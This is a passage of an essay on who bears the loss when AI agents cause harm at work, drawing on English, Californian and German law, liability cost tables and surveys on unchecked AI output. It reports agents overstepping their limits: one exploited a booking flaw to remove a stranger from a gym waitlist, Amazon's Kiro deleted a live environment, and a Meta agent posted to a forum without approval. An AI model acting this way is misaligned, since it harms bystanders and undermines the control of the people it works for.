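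The drafters apply this to a National Health Service hospital trust that buys an AI diagnostic tool. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust can't avoid liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is part of the care it took on. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, add that the trust could then ask the developer for a contribution. Its chances of getting one may depend on the terms it negotiated, and Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) stresses the need for a contractual route to recovery.

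According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), whoever owes a non-delegable duty is likely to be liable when an AI causes the harm they had to prevent, even if they were not negligent in allowing its use. This may be the document's most important point for patients. The outcome is less clear if the developer wasn't negligent either. In *Woodland*, a contractor's carelessness triggered the duty, and an AI tool can't be careless in law. A court could read the hospital example as covering any defect in the tool, or only defects that somebody should have prevented.

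Few outsiders will benefit from non-delegable duties, which Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe as rare. They give prisons, care homes and schools as examples. Employers also owe their own staff a non-delegable duty to provide a safe system of work. A company that sells boiler plans almost certainly owes no such duty to its customers' neighbours.

The drafters also consider how a victim could prove what caused the harm when nobody can reconstruct what the AI did. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) describes several ways courts can help. If a defendant's own breach of duty left a gap in the evidence, a judge may treat the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. The drafters suggest this could apply to a developer that should have recorded the AI's inputs and didn't. It might also apply to a heating company whose log can't distinguish the coordinator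 from her AI agent, if a court decides that reasonable care required a better log.

Another principle covers harm that several careless parties cause together. The drafters imagine two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system, that negligently discharge equal amounts into a river. Neither discharge alone would raise the pollution to a harmful level, but together they do. A court may hold each plant liable for materially contributing to the damage.

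These principles help a victim who can't prove the rest of the claim, but only if the defendant was careless. The drafters are confident that English law can cope with AI in the sense that its rules produce an answer, but sometimes that answer leaves the victim with nothing. Mandagere reports their view that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure hard to predict. The Law Gazette reported that the drafters also accept that "liability gaps" may emerge over proving causation.

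### The same mistake by a clerk and by an AI agent

Suppose the heating company still employed a clerk to clean its list, and after years of doing it well he misread a column and deleted the prepaid customers. A court would probably call that negligent, even though everyone makes such mistakes sometimes, because the test is whether a reasonable clerk would have misread the column on this occasion. The company would then have to pay the neighbor, even though it had trained the clerk, supervised him and kept backups.

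An AI agent could make the same mistake in the employee's place, even after the company tested it for a month, blocked bulk deletion and had someone review a sensible sample of the changes. In that case no employee was careless, so the company isn't vicariously liable. The company was also careful, so it isn't liable for its own negligence, and the neighbor pays for her own floor.

Negligence law is therefore much stricter on employers when people do the work than when AI agents do. Courts treat an employee's lapse of attention as a wrong, even though nobody can avoid every lapse, and the employer pays for it as a cost of employing people. When an AI agent does the work, courts look at how people chose, set up and supervised it. If they did so sensibly, the victims bear the losses from any remaining errors. In the billing example, $30 of expected loss a month remained even when a clerk did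 the full 2.4 hours of checking. Under negligence law, the customers would bear that loss unless they had some other claim.

Legal scholars have argued that current liability rules reward automation. Diamantis (2023), in *Employed Algorithms*, argues that rules designed for human employees fit software badly, and that some corporations are already automating work partly to reduce their liability. Phillip Morgan, in *The Cambridge Handbook of Private Law and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), makes a similar argument about English law, under which a business that replaces an employee with an AI system no longer has vicarious liability for that employee's mistakes.

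A hypothetical job shows the firm's incentive to use an AI agent. A clerk costs $15 each time he does the job, and once in 1,000 times he makes a careless error that costs an outsider $15,000. An agent costs $2 each time. In the table, the firm pays for all of the clerk's errors and, under current law, for none of the agent's, because nobody was careless.

| Who does the job | Cost of the work | Expected harm to outsiders | Total cost | Firm pays under current law | Firm pays if liable for the AI agent's errors |
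|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | $15 | $15 | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| AI agent with twice the clerk's error rate | $2 | $30 | $32 | $2 | $32 |
| AI agent with half the clerk's error rate | $2 | $7.50 | $9.50 | $2 | $9.50 |

Under current law, the firm saves $28 by switching to the less accurate AI agent, although the switch leaves society as a whole $2 worse off. If the firm had to pay for the agent's errors, it would keep the clerk until a better agent was available. With the more accurate agent, the firm is right to automate under either rule. But under current law, outsiders harmed by the agent get nothing, whereas the clerk's victims would have been compensated.

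The example exaggerates the gap by assuming that nobody is ever careless with an AI agent, when in practice somebody often will be, as the coordinator was. For most office jobs, automation probably saves far more in wages than in damages, so firms would automate even if they had to pay for every error. The incentive probably matters most in work where mistakes are expensive and harm strangers.

### Treating the AI agent like an employee

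One response is to extend the employer's liability to harm caused by software. Anat Lior's *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) proposes doing this by analogy, treating the AI as an agent and the person or company it acts for as its principal. The principal is then strictly liable for the harm, as an employer is under respondeat superior. Courts could in theory adopt this without legislation. Morgan would instead have the legislature create a statutory form of vicarious liability for AI. Courts would then not have to pretend that software is a person, which English judges seem unlikely to do after the Legal Statement.

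Diamantis proposes that a corporation "employs" an algorithm if it has substantial control over the algorithm and gets substantial benefits from it, and that the corporation should then answer for the algorithm as it would for a human employee. The heating company would probably meet this test, since it sets the AI agent's permissions and gets a clean list. The vendor might meet it too, since it can change the model overnight and collects a subscription. A court would then have to choose between them or make both liable.

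Any version also needs a standard for judging the AI agent's conduct. Employers pay for harm an employee causes only when the employee has committed a wrong. If firms had to pay whenever an AI agent caused harm, they would be liable for some accidents that even a careful clerk would have caused, and some firms might keep a clerk who is less accurate than the agent to avoid that liability.

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, proposes objective standards for AI agents, based on how an actor behaved rather than its state of mind. Many legal rules depend on intent, and AI agents, at least present ones, don't have intentions in the human sense. A firm that acts through software might therefore escape rules that would apply if it acted through people. The objective standards could include a duty of reasonable care, strict liability,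 or a presumption that the actor intended the foreseeable results of what it did. The people and organizations that deploy the AI agent would be responsible for meeting the standard.

In the customer list case, a court could ask whether a reasonable clerk would have deleted the records of 1,900 prepaid customers. A reasonable clerk plainly would not have, so the neighbor wins without anyone having to work out what went on inside the model. The comparison works less well for mistakes that no clerk could make. A person who misunderstood "inactive" would probably have asked someone after the first few hundred records, or stopped for the night, while the AI agent finished in twenty minutes. Judges would have to decide whether to assume that the reasonable clerk works at human speed or at the agent's.

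Herbosch doubts that the law needs any of this, because he thinks existing negligence and product liability law can handle harm from AI agents. Negligence already applies to everything people do before the agent acts, including which agent they choose, what they let it access, how they test it and who they assign to monitor it. The standard of care can also rise without new legislation. A failure that surprised everyone in 2025 may be common knowledge by 2027, and a firm that ignores it then is careless. The Legal Statement supports his view, since it expects developers and deployers to be liable for what an AI does autonomously unless the harm was unforeseeable.

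This is a good answer to the claim that nobody is responsible for what AI agents do, but a weaker one to Morgan and Diamantis, whose complaint is about the errors that remain after everyone has been careful. Foreseeing those errors doesn't make a firm liable for them if preventing them would cost more than it saves. Product liability may cover some of the resulting harm, but under current UK law its strict form probably doesn't apply to software sold without a physical product. The EU has extended its own rules to software.

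The gap that leaves victims to bear the loss is probably narrower for now than its critics suggest, because customers often have contracts and most accidents still involve a worker who clicked "always allow". It will widen as firms remove that worker. When an AI agent starts itself every night and no employee reads the results, the victim can't point to an individual's carelessness and has to argue that the company designed the whole process badly, which is harder to prove.

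### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. This covers the heating company and its coordinator, who used the AI, as well as the vendor. Air Canada could not have made its argument about the chatbot in a California court under this law.

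The California Senate Judiciary Committee found no case in which a defendant had successfully used the argument that the bill bans, and it described the bill as ruling the argument out in advance. Plaintiffs still have to prove every element of their claim. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, wrote that it would not make a plaintiff's case any easier to prove.

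Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that the ban would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The enacted section expressly allows evidence on all three.

Foreseeability is the exception that matters most for AI agents. The heating company can argue that nobody could have expected the agent to do what it did, and cite a month of clean test results as evidence. That argument denies that a human was careless, so it differs in law from the argument that the agent acted by itself, which denies that any human is responsible and which the company can't use. A defendant can often support both arguments with the same facts, though. The more independently an AI agent behaves, the easier it may be to argue that its latest mistake was unforeseeable.

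The section also lets a defendant argue that another "person or entity" shares the fault. The AI agent is presumably neither, so a jury couldn't assign it a share of the blame, but the company could try to assign a share to the vendor. In California, each defendant pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering, so blaming the vendor can reduce what the victim collects if the vendor is bankrupt or can't be made to pay. For financial losses such as repair bills, the victim can normally collect the full amount from any defendant at fault.

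### The federal position

The White House also wants to rely on lawsuits under existing law, rather than new rules, to keep AI safe, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Experts say, however, that US law may not cover AI agents that act outside their instructions. Members of Congress are drafting bills.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has taken the same line. He told senators in April that the FTC would use its existing powers against AI-assisted fraud and deceptive claims about AI but should not become a general AI regulator (Koenig 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). He was blunter at a Reuters event on September 25. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* quotes him comparing an AI agent to a tool: when someone tells a tool to do something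 and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Ferguson also objected to language that makes AI agents sound like people, because he thinks companies use it to avoid liability for results they caused.

The comparison fits a worker who tells an AI agent to send misleading emails. It fits the customer list case less well, since the coordinator never told the agent to delete anyone with a prepaid plan. The comparison also concerns FTC enforcement, and the FTC Act gives individuals no right to sue, so the agency could take a company to court over its AI agents without the neighbor receiving anything.

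Some statutes that allow victims to sue require proof of intent. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told the Senate that civil and criminal hacking laws are poorly suited to AI agents. The main federal statute covers someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without permission, but the person who set the agent to work may not have intended that access.

### Losses nobody sues over

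An Australian man's attempt to book a gym class in August 2026 raised most of these questions, though the loss will never reach a court. The man, whom reporters call Andrew, was using an AI agent at home for personal use, so no employer was involved. He ran it on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects to a model of the user's choice, in this case Anthropic's Claude. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reports that he was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent had found that the gym's software let any user cancel anyone else's booking. It told him it had tested this on the person in first place, so he was now third.

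Andrew told the agent to undo the removal. It couldn't, because the software checked permissions when someone tried to add another person to a list but not when someone removed them. The stranger would have to rejoin at the back. Andrew then had the agent report the flaw to the software company, but nobody appears to have told the stranger.

Accounts differ on the order of events. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) says the agent removed the stranger after Andrew asked to move up. The Next Web notes that the first cancellation came before he asked, according to the original report by Australia's ABC. The order could determine whether he was careless. Florian Roth, a security researcher, pointed out that Andrew had asked for something the gym offered no legitimate way to do, which arguably invited the agent to look for an illegitimate one. That criticism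 is much weaker if the agent had already acted. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cybersecurity agency, says he did not explicitly approve the removal.

Hayden Delaney, an Australian technology lawyer, listed four parties who might be liable: the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model and the operator of the vulnerable booking system. But the stranger lost only a place in a line. Negligence law would probably not compensate that loss, and no lawyer would take the case even if it did.

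If Andrew had been an assistant booking a class for his boss, the booking would have fallen within the scope of his employment, and his employer could have afforded to pay. But the stranger would still have had no loss that a court would compensate.

Harm can be large in total even when no victim loses enough to have a reason to sue. If a booking company's AI agent pushes 20,000 people down waiting lists and each loses something worth $8, the harm comes to $160,000. Moffatt did bring a claim for a few hundred dollars, but he had access to a cheap tribunal, knew which company had misled him, and had the chatbot's answer to prove it.

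The stranger at the gym knew none of this, and someone who finds their place gone from the booking app is likely to blame a glitch or themselves. Many people harmed by an office AI agent won't know it was responsible either, such as a supplier whose bid it filed in the wrong folder or a job applicant whose email it archived unread. Every US state requires companies to notify people when certain kinds of personal data leak, but no general rule requires a company to tell an applicant that software discarded their application, and the company itself may not know unless somebody checks.

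## What comes back to the worker: repayment, dismissal and blame

If the neighbor with the soaked floor wins her claim, the heating company or its insurer pays her, and the marketing coordinator who clicked "always allow" initially pays nothing. The law sometimes lets the coordinator's employer demand the money from her, but employers seldom do. Her manager's decision about her job usually matters more to her. Repayment and that decision both affect the worker's share of the loss, which in the earlier example determined how long the billing clerk spent checking.

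### Whether the employer can send the worker the bill

Vicarious liability lets the victim sue the employer, but the employee remains liable too. The neighbor could therefore sue the coordinator personally. She probably wouldn't while the company can pay, but she might if it went bankrupt.

In England, an employer that has paid a victim can in principle reclaim the money from the careless employee. The leading case began in 1949, when a truck driver named Lister reversed into his father, who worked alongside him. A government committee described the case in the Ministry of Labour and National Service's *Lister v. The Romford Ice and Cold Storage Company Limited* (1959). The father won £1,600 from the company, and its insurers paid. Without asking the company, the insurers then sued the son to get the money back, using an insurer's right to take over the claims of a customer it has paid. In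 1956 the House of Lords, then the highest UK court, upheld the insurers' win. All the judges agreed that an employee owes the employer a contractual duty to take care. By three to two, they refused to read into the driver's contract a promise that the employer's insurance would protect him.

LawTeacher, a legal education site, still described the decision as good law in March 2026. An English employer could therefore try to reclaim the cost of the neighbor's floor from a careless coordinator.

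An employer probably wouldn't sue its worker to recover the money. The committee looked for other cases and found them "exceedingly infrequent". Employers accepted that ordinary carelessness happens from time to time, and when the misconduct was serious they had usually dismissed the worker and saw no point in suing. Some of the few cases were not really aimed at the worker. One employer won more than £9,000 against a driver in order to reach the driver's own insurers. In another, a court in Sunderland ordered a crane driver to repay £110 at £1 a month, which would take more than nine years.

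Many insurers had also promised in 1953 not to pursue employees over injuries to fellow employees unless the employer consented. That promise would not have covered the neighbor, who was not a fellow employee. But suing staff still hurts morale, and most employees still can't pay a large claim.

Britain's trade unions wanted a law to protect workers from these claims. The committee advised against one, partly because it thought workers would be less careful if they did not face the consequences of carelessness. This moral hazard argument is hard to reconcile with the committee's own finding that workers almost never paid. Employers don't carry out the threat and most workers have never heard of it, so it can't do much to make anyone careful.

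### California and Germany

California mostly puts the loss on the employer. Its *Labor Code section 2802*, reproduced by Public.Law, requires employers to cover "necessary expenditures or losses" that employees incur as a direct consequence of doing their jobs or obeying instructions. If the neighbor sued a California coordinator personally, the company would normally have to cover the coordinator's legal costs and any damages. The rule dates from 1937, and for more than sixty years almost all lawsuits under it were about losses of this kind, according to *Litigating California Wage & Hour Class and PAGA Actions*, a guide by the law firm Seyfarth Shaw. Workers now also use it to reclaim ordinary expenses.

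The protection has limits. Another section of the code makes an employee liable to the employer for a "culpable degree of negligence", and a company could argue that a loss was not "necessary" if the employee caused it with a banned tool. An employee whose manager told her to use the AI agent has a much better claim, because the statute expressly covers obedience to instructions, even unlawful ones, unless she believed they were unlawful. A neighboring section, which Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) summarizes, makes employers cover losses caused by their own lack of ordinary care. A coordinator could cite it if the company had given every marketing account the power to delete customer records in bulk.

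German labor courts divide the loss according to how careless the employee was. An employee who was only slightly careless pays nothing. For ordinary carelessness, the court splits the loss after considering the employee's pay, the danger of the work and whether the employer could have insured against the accident. An employee who was grossly careless normally pays in full, but the court can reduce the amount if it is far out of proportion to their wages. An employee who meant to cause the harm can expect no reduction. If an outsider sues the employee directly, the employer must cover the part the employee would not have owed under these rules.

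The Federal Labor Court applied them in 2010 to a cleaner at a medical practice who tried to silence an alarm on an MRI scanner. She pressed the wrong button, which shut down the magnet and caused tens of thousands of euros of damage. The court considered this grossly careless but limited what she owed to €3,840, a year's pay from her part-time job.

A worker who runs an AI agent on a system they don't understand is in a similar position. A German court would probably ask what the coordinator knew about the agent and whether the company had trained her. Approving 1,900 deletions after reading three could count as ordinary or gross carelessness, depending on the answers.

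The German approach is the closest of the three to the optimal contract in Holmstrom's model, because the worker bears only part of the risk. It may also deter carelessness more than the harsher English rule, because an employer can realistically collect a few months' pay. But a worker can't predict how a judge will classify a mistake, especially when nobody has settled what counts as careful use of an AI agent.

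### What dismissal costs

An employer can punish a worker without going to court. In most US states it can dismiss an employee for almost any reason, and elsewhere it usually can if it follows a fair procedure. It can also withhold a bonus, pass the worker over for promotion or give the interesting projects to someone else.

Dismissal costs the worker about the same amount however large the accident was, so the worker's loss is smallest relative to the harm in the largest accidents, where care matters most. The $10,000 that the billing clerk would lose is 67% of a $15,000 flood, 5% of a $200,000 fraud and 0.2% of a $5 million data leak.

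These figures also assume that the firm always finds out and dismisses him. If the chance of dismissal is one in four, the $200,000 fraud costs him $2,500 on average, and he checks for about 15 minutes instead of 57. The firm may keep him because replacing an experienced employee is expensive, or because the manager who approved the AI agent doesn't want an inquiry into who allowed what. But some people would mind the shame of a serious mistake more than the lost pay, so the $10,000 figure could be too low.

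### How two courts divided the cost of invented cases

Lawyers have more to lose than most office workers because they depend on a license and a reputation that follow them to the next job. They are also responsible for what they file, regardless of who or what drafted it. Since 2023, judges have repeatedly caught lawyers citing cases that an AI tool invented.

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance case, a lawyer at one firm used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to a second firm working for the same client. Lawyers there turned it into a brief without checking the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. In May 2025 the special master, a retired judge handling disputes over evidence, ordered the two firms to pay the other side $31,100. He imposed no penalty on any individual lawyer. He also refused to order the disclosure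 of evidence that the brief had requested, so the mistake also harmed the client, who had no part in it.

Two months later, a federal judge in Alabama divided the consequences differently in *Johnson v. Dunn*. A partner at a large firm had added citations from ChatGPT to two filings. The judge publicly reprimanded him and two colleagues and removed all three from the case, so the client, a former head of Alabama's prison system, lost three of his lawyers. She also referred them to the state bar and made them show her order to their other clients. She did not sanction the firm, because it had warned its lawyers about AI and acted responsibly when it learned of the problem.

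A person signed the document in both cases, so the cases are better evidence about failing to check a draft than about letting an AI agent act alone. They do show that professional discipline can seriously hurt an individual even when the employer could have paid. The judge in Alabama thought fines had failed to stop lawyers from citing invented cases, and chose penalties that would damage their reputations instead.

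The Alabama result also gives firms a reason to write an AI policy. A sensible policy that the firm enforces is a good reason to spare the firm. But a firm could adopt a policy that bans unchecked AI output, set deadlines that nobody could meet if they checked everything, and point to the policy when someone is caught breaking it.

### Amazon, Kiro and "user error"

A dispute at Amazon raised the same question about an AI agent that could act on live systems. In July 2025 the company released Kiro, a coding tool that can make changes as well as suggest them. In an internal memo that November, Amazon urged engineers to use Kiro and said it did not plan to support additional outside AI development tools, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). Managers wanted 80% of developers to use AI every week, and they tracked who did.

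In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, failed for 13 hours. The public learned that Amazon's AI agent Kiro was involved in February 2026, when the Financial Times published an account based on four unnamed people familiar with the matter. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarizes that account. It says engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" on which the service ran. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening, and that this was one of at least two recent outages involving AI tools. The employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

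Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It called the interruption an "extremely limited event" that affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. No customers had contacted Amazon about it. The company also called the claim of a second AWS incident "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

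TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon did not confirm or deny that Kiro had deleted the environment. Its defense, which a spokesperson gave to The Stack, was that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that the engineer was using a role (a set of permissions that an account can take on) with "broader permissions than expected". Two people normally had to approve Kiro's changes, according to Gizmodo, but the engineer's wider access apparently bypassed this requirement.

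Both accounts could be true. The AI agent may have chosen a drastic fix, and it could only carry it out because someone had set the permissions too wide. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. But an experienced engineer would be much less likely to delete it as a repair, so it matters that the AI agent made the choice. The sources on both sides also have interests. The newspaper's were anonymous, and Amazon, which sells Kiro to other companies, would much rather blame a user than the tool.

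"User error" also doesn't identify which user made the error. The engineer may have chosen the wrong role, or someone else may have set up the role badly earlier. If the permissions were broader than the engineer expected, the engineer didn't knowingly take the risk. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at another company, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands on live systems without a colleague's review. On that view, the mistake was mainly the company's.

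Amazon did not mention disciplining anyone in its rebuttal. It announced new safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The Stack noted that Amazon didn't explain who counted as a peer or whether the rule covered access by an AI agent. The safeguards suggest Amazon saw a gap in its own controls as well as a mistake by one engineer.

A similar argument followed in March, after four serious incidents hit Amazon's retail website in one week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document that first listed changes made with generative AI as a factor in a pattern of incidents. Someone deleted that reference before the staff meeting about the document. Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and that only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that the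 tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. The company again called this user error, but added that its own systems had let the error do more damage than it should have.

### Blame for a system the worker doesn't control

These disputes suggest the opposite worry to moral hazard, that the worker may bear too much of the loss. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2016) studied accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator in a "moral crumple zone" takes the blame and so protects the technology, even if they had little control over what it did.

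The best-known case since then involves a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road but was looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber, although federal investigators criticized its supervision of operators. The company had also recently cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Vasquez could have prevented the crash by watching the road, but Uber had left one person to monitor a car that nearly always drove well, a dull job that people do badly.

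Something similar can happen in any office where a manager wants staff to use AI agents and a log records everything under the employee's name. Amazon's targets for AI use show how strong the pressure can be. According to Asia Business Daily's *Amazon Encourages Use of In-house AI Tool 'Kiro'*, the news site The Information reported in February that managers tracked how often each employee used AI tools, and that this counted in evaluations and promotions. Some employees responded by running AI agents on pointless tasks to climb an unofficial internal leaderboard, which Amazon shut down in May.

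In October, Amazon changed its tone and told engineers in a memo that if AI doesn't help their work, "that is a finding, not a failing" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). This ought to make it easier to refuse to use an AI agent for a risky job. But in the same memo, Amazon asks managers to look into the tenth of their staff who use AI least, and warns that people who don't adopt it are falling behind. Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, notes that the memo does not mention whether usage affects formal reviews or promotions. An engineer who expects usage to affect them will probably keep using the tool.

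### When blame makes people careful

A penalty makes a worker more careful only if care would have made the accident less likely. In the earlier example, the billing clerk could remove almost all the risk by checking long enough. Suppose instead that he can check for only half of it. Of the 2% risk in each monthly run, half comes from wrong attachments, which he can spot. The other half comes from a permission setting that he can't see, which sometimes lets the AI agent send a whole folder of bank details. The chance of an accident after x hours of checking is now

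p(x) = 0.01 + 0.01e^(−2x)

The firm can't tell the two causes apart, so it imposes the same penalty for any accident. The worker's time is still worth $60 an hour, and delegation still saves him $180.

| Penalty after an accident | Hours of checking | Chance of an accident | Expected penalty | Clerk's gain from delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 2% | $0 | $180 |
| $10,000 | 0.6 | 1.3% | $130 | $14 |
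| $20,000 | 0.95 | 1.15% | $230 | −$107 |
| $40,000 | 1.3 | 1.08% | $430 | −$328 |

A $10,000 penalty reduces the risk of an accident considerably. Raising it to $20,000 lowers the risk by only another 0.15 percentage points but costs the clerk $100 more on average. At $20,000, $200 of his $230 expected penalty is for accidents he could not have prevented.

If he is free to refuse to delegate, the larger penalty of $20,000 would lead him to send the statements by hand. He would be right to, because the hidden setting alone creates $2,000 a month in expected losses, while delegation saves only $180. So blaming people for things they can't control can still discourage them from delegating jobs that are too dangerous to delegate.

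A usage target removes that benefit. If refusing to use the AI agent would cost the clerk more than $107 a month in bonuses and promotion prospects, he delegates anyway. The penalty still makes him check a little more, but now it mostly punishes him for bad luck. The person who can change the setting may have no reason to look at it, because the clerk takes the blame whenever it causes an accident.

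In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, August 2026), a developer on the Kiro team describes an AI agent that investigates failures in the service. After an alarm at 2:33 one Sunday morning, the agent took less than 14 minutes to write a diagnosis with evidence and a recommended next step. The engineer on call read it and decided what to do. If the diagnosis had been wrong, the engineer would have been an obvious person to blame, despite reading it in the middle of the night and not having done the investigation. However, 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data, so most of what it does can't damage anything directly. That leaves the engineer responsible for a decision that a person can reasonably make.

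Firms can avoid much of the unfairness by judging what the worker did instead of the outcome. A manager could ask whether the coordinator had read the approval requests, whether they contained enough information to reveal the mistake, and whether she could have refused the task. Answering these questions is harder than finding her name in the log. Managers who already know about the flood will also tend to overestimate how easily she could have foreseen it.

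Harsh penalties also make people hide mistakes. If the coordinator noticed and reported the missing households an hour after the deletion, IT staff could restore them from that morning's backup, and no customer would lose a visit. But if she expected to be fired for admitting the mistake, she might say nothing and hope nobody traced it to her.

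## Costs that fall on coworkers

At the heating company, the IT staff who rebuild the database and the people who take the customers' calls didn't choose to use the AI agent, and it didn't save them any time. Coworkers also often get smaller amounts of extra work when someone sends them a report or code that an AI produced and nobody has read.

### Where the saved hours go

Suppose a purchasing manager has an AI agent write a comparison of boiler suppliers and email it to eight colleagues. This saves her three hours. Reading the comparison and fixing its errors first would take her an hour, so she doesn't. Her colleagues then each spend half an hour working out which figures are wrong. That takes four hours in total, so the company loses an hour overall. If she had checked the comparison first, she would still have saved two hours and her colleagues would have lost no time.

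Her colleagues are also badly placed to check the work, because they don't know what she asked for or which parts she has already looked at. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering quoted in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026), points out that people usually know when they have finished making something. Someone checking for errors doesn't know whether there are any, so it is harder to know when to stop.

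Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, asked 1,534 people at Microsoft what counts as good and bad practice when a colleague uses AI on work that reaches them. Of those who answered, 63.6% said the sender should read and verify the work first, and 18.9% said senders should not save time by making more work for the reader. Adding "please verify" didn't satisfy some respondents, since the reader still has to do the checking. The survey covers one technology company, and it measures what people expect of each other rather than how often they fail to do it. Tobi Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, has also complained about AI work that colleagues pass on in this way, which he calls "slop grenades", according to Southern (2026), in *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers*.

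An AI agent's mistake in a system everyone uses is much harder for coworkers to ignore or send back than a bad report, because they keep doing work that depends on the mistake, as the heating company's staff did for three weeks.

### What the "workslop" survey measured

The best-known figures come from a September 2025 survey by the workplace coaching company BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab. The researchers coined "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks substance. They wrote that it "transfers the effort from creator to receiver" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

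BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"* reports a survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers, 40% of whom said they had received workslop in the past month. It found that recipients spent an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes on each instance, about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have needed to do the work properly. If so, sending workslop wastes time overall, even before counting the time the sender spent on it.

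BetterUp put the cost of workslop at more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 employees. It also gave a figure of $186 a month per employee, but another of its documents, *The hidden cost of workslop*, shows that this covers only employees who receive workslop. The average across all employees is about $74 a month.

These findings rely on people's memories and their judgments of colleagues. Recipients had to guess whether an AI had written something, and they probably remember the most annoying cases best. The estimate doesn't subtract the time AI saved the senders or the bad work that people would have produced anyway. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) notes that poor memos and slides were common well before AI. BetterUp also sells the kind of training it recommends as a remedy.

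The numbers don't fit together very well either. Respondents estimated that 15.4% of the work they received was workslop. In a survey that Choudhuri and colleagues cite, the time lost was 3.4 hours a month, or about two incidents. If two incidents were 15.4% of someone's incoming work, that person would receive only about 13 pieces of work a month, which is very few for an office job.

The article *ה-AI חסך לכם זמן?* (2026), on the Israeli news site Walla, reports an international study in which about 66% of workers had spent extra time checking colleagues' faulty AI output.

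Senders' own admissions are more convincing, because people seldom exaggerate their faults. *Why People Create AI "Workslop"* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) reports that 53% of respondents admitted sending colleagues at least some AI-generated work that was unhelpful, low effort or low quality. One in ten said that half or more of the AI-generated work they sent was like this. The article attributes this mainly to management. Senders said they had too much to do, and 41% of respondents said leaders had encouraged them to use AI without giving detailed instructions.

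The transfer of work is probably common, but the dollar figure is a rough guess. The survey also covers AI-generated content in general, and nobody has a comparable estimate for the hours colleagues spend fixing AI agents' mistakes.

### Why a coworker seldom has a legal claim

Someone who spends an evening fixing damage caused by a colleague's AI agent usually can't recover anything from that colleague. Damages for negligence rarely cover wasted time, and coworkers have no stronger claim to them than strangers. IT staff's contracts probably also make such repairs part of their job, since the company employs them to fix databases regardless of who broke them.

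Wage law helps some coworkers. In the United States, employers generally have to pay hourly staff for any work the employer knows about, at time and a half beyond 40 hours a week. An hourly technician could probably claim pay for the unpaid evenings, but many salaried professionals fall outside the overtime rules. The technician's claim would be against the company, so the coordinator would pay nothing.

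Coworkers have even more difficulty claiming compensation for lost work. If the AI agent deletes a forecast that an analyst spent a month building, the forecast normally belongs to the employer, and the analyst has already received that month's salary. She may miss a bonus or promotion because of the loss, but employers usually have wide discretion over both.

Coworkers have a better chance if an AI agent leaks their personal data, since privacy law may protect them as it protects anyone else. Even then, they may struggle to make the employer pay, as Morrisons employees did when they sued the company over the payroll leak and lost.

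The company's accounts don't show the loss clearly either. A salaried technician is paid the same whether he spends Tuesday upgrading the telephone system or rebuilding the customer list, and the budget has no line for the delayed upgrade. The coordinator may truthfully report in a staff survey that AI saved her two days. If the company measures the benefits of AI by asking its users, it will count those two days but not the evenings spent on repairs.

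### The forum reply at Meta

In March 2026, a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyze it. The Information reported that the agent then posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The answer was meant only for the engineer, according to The Verge, as quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026).

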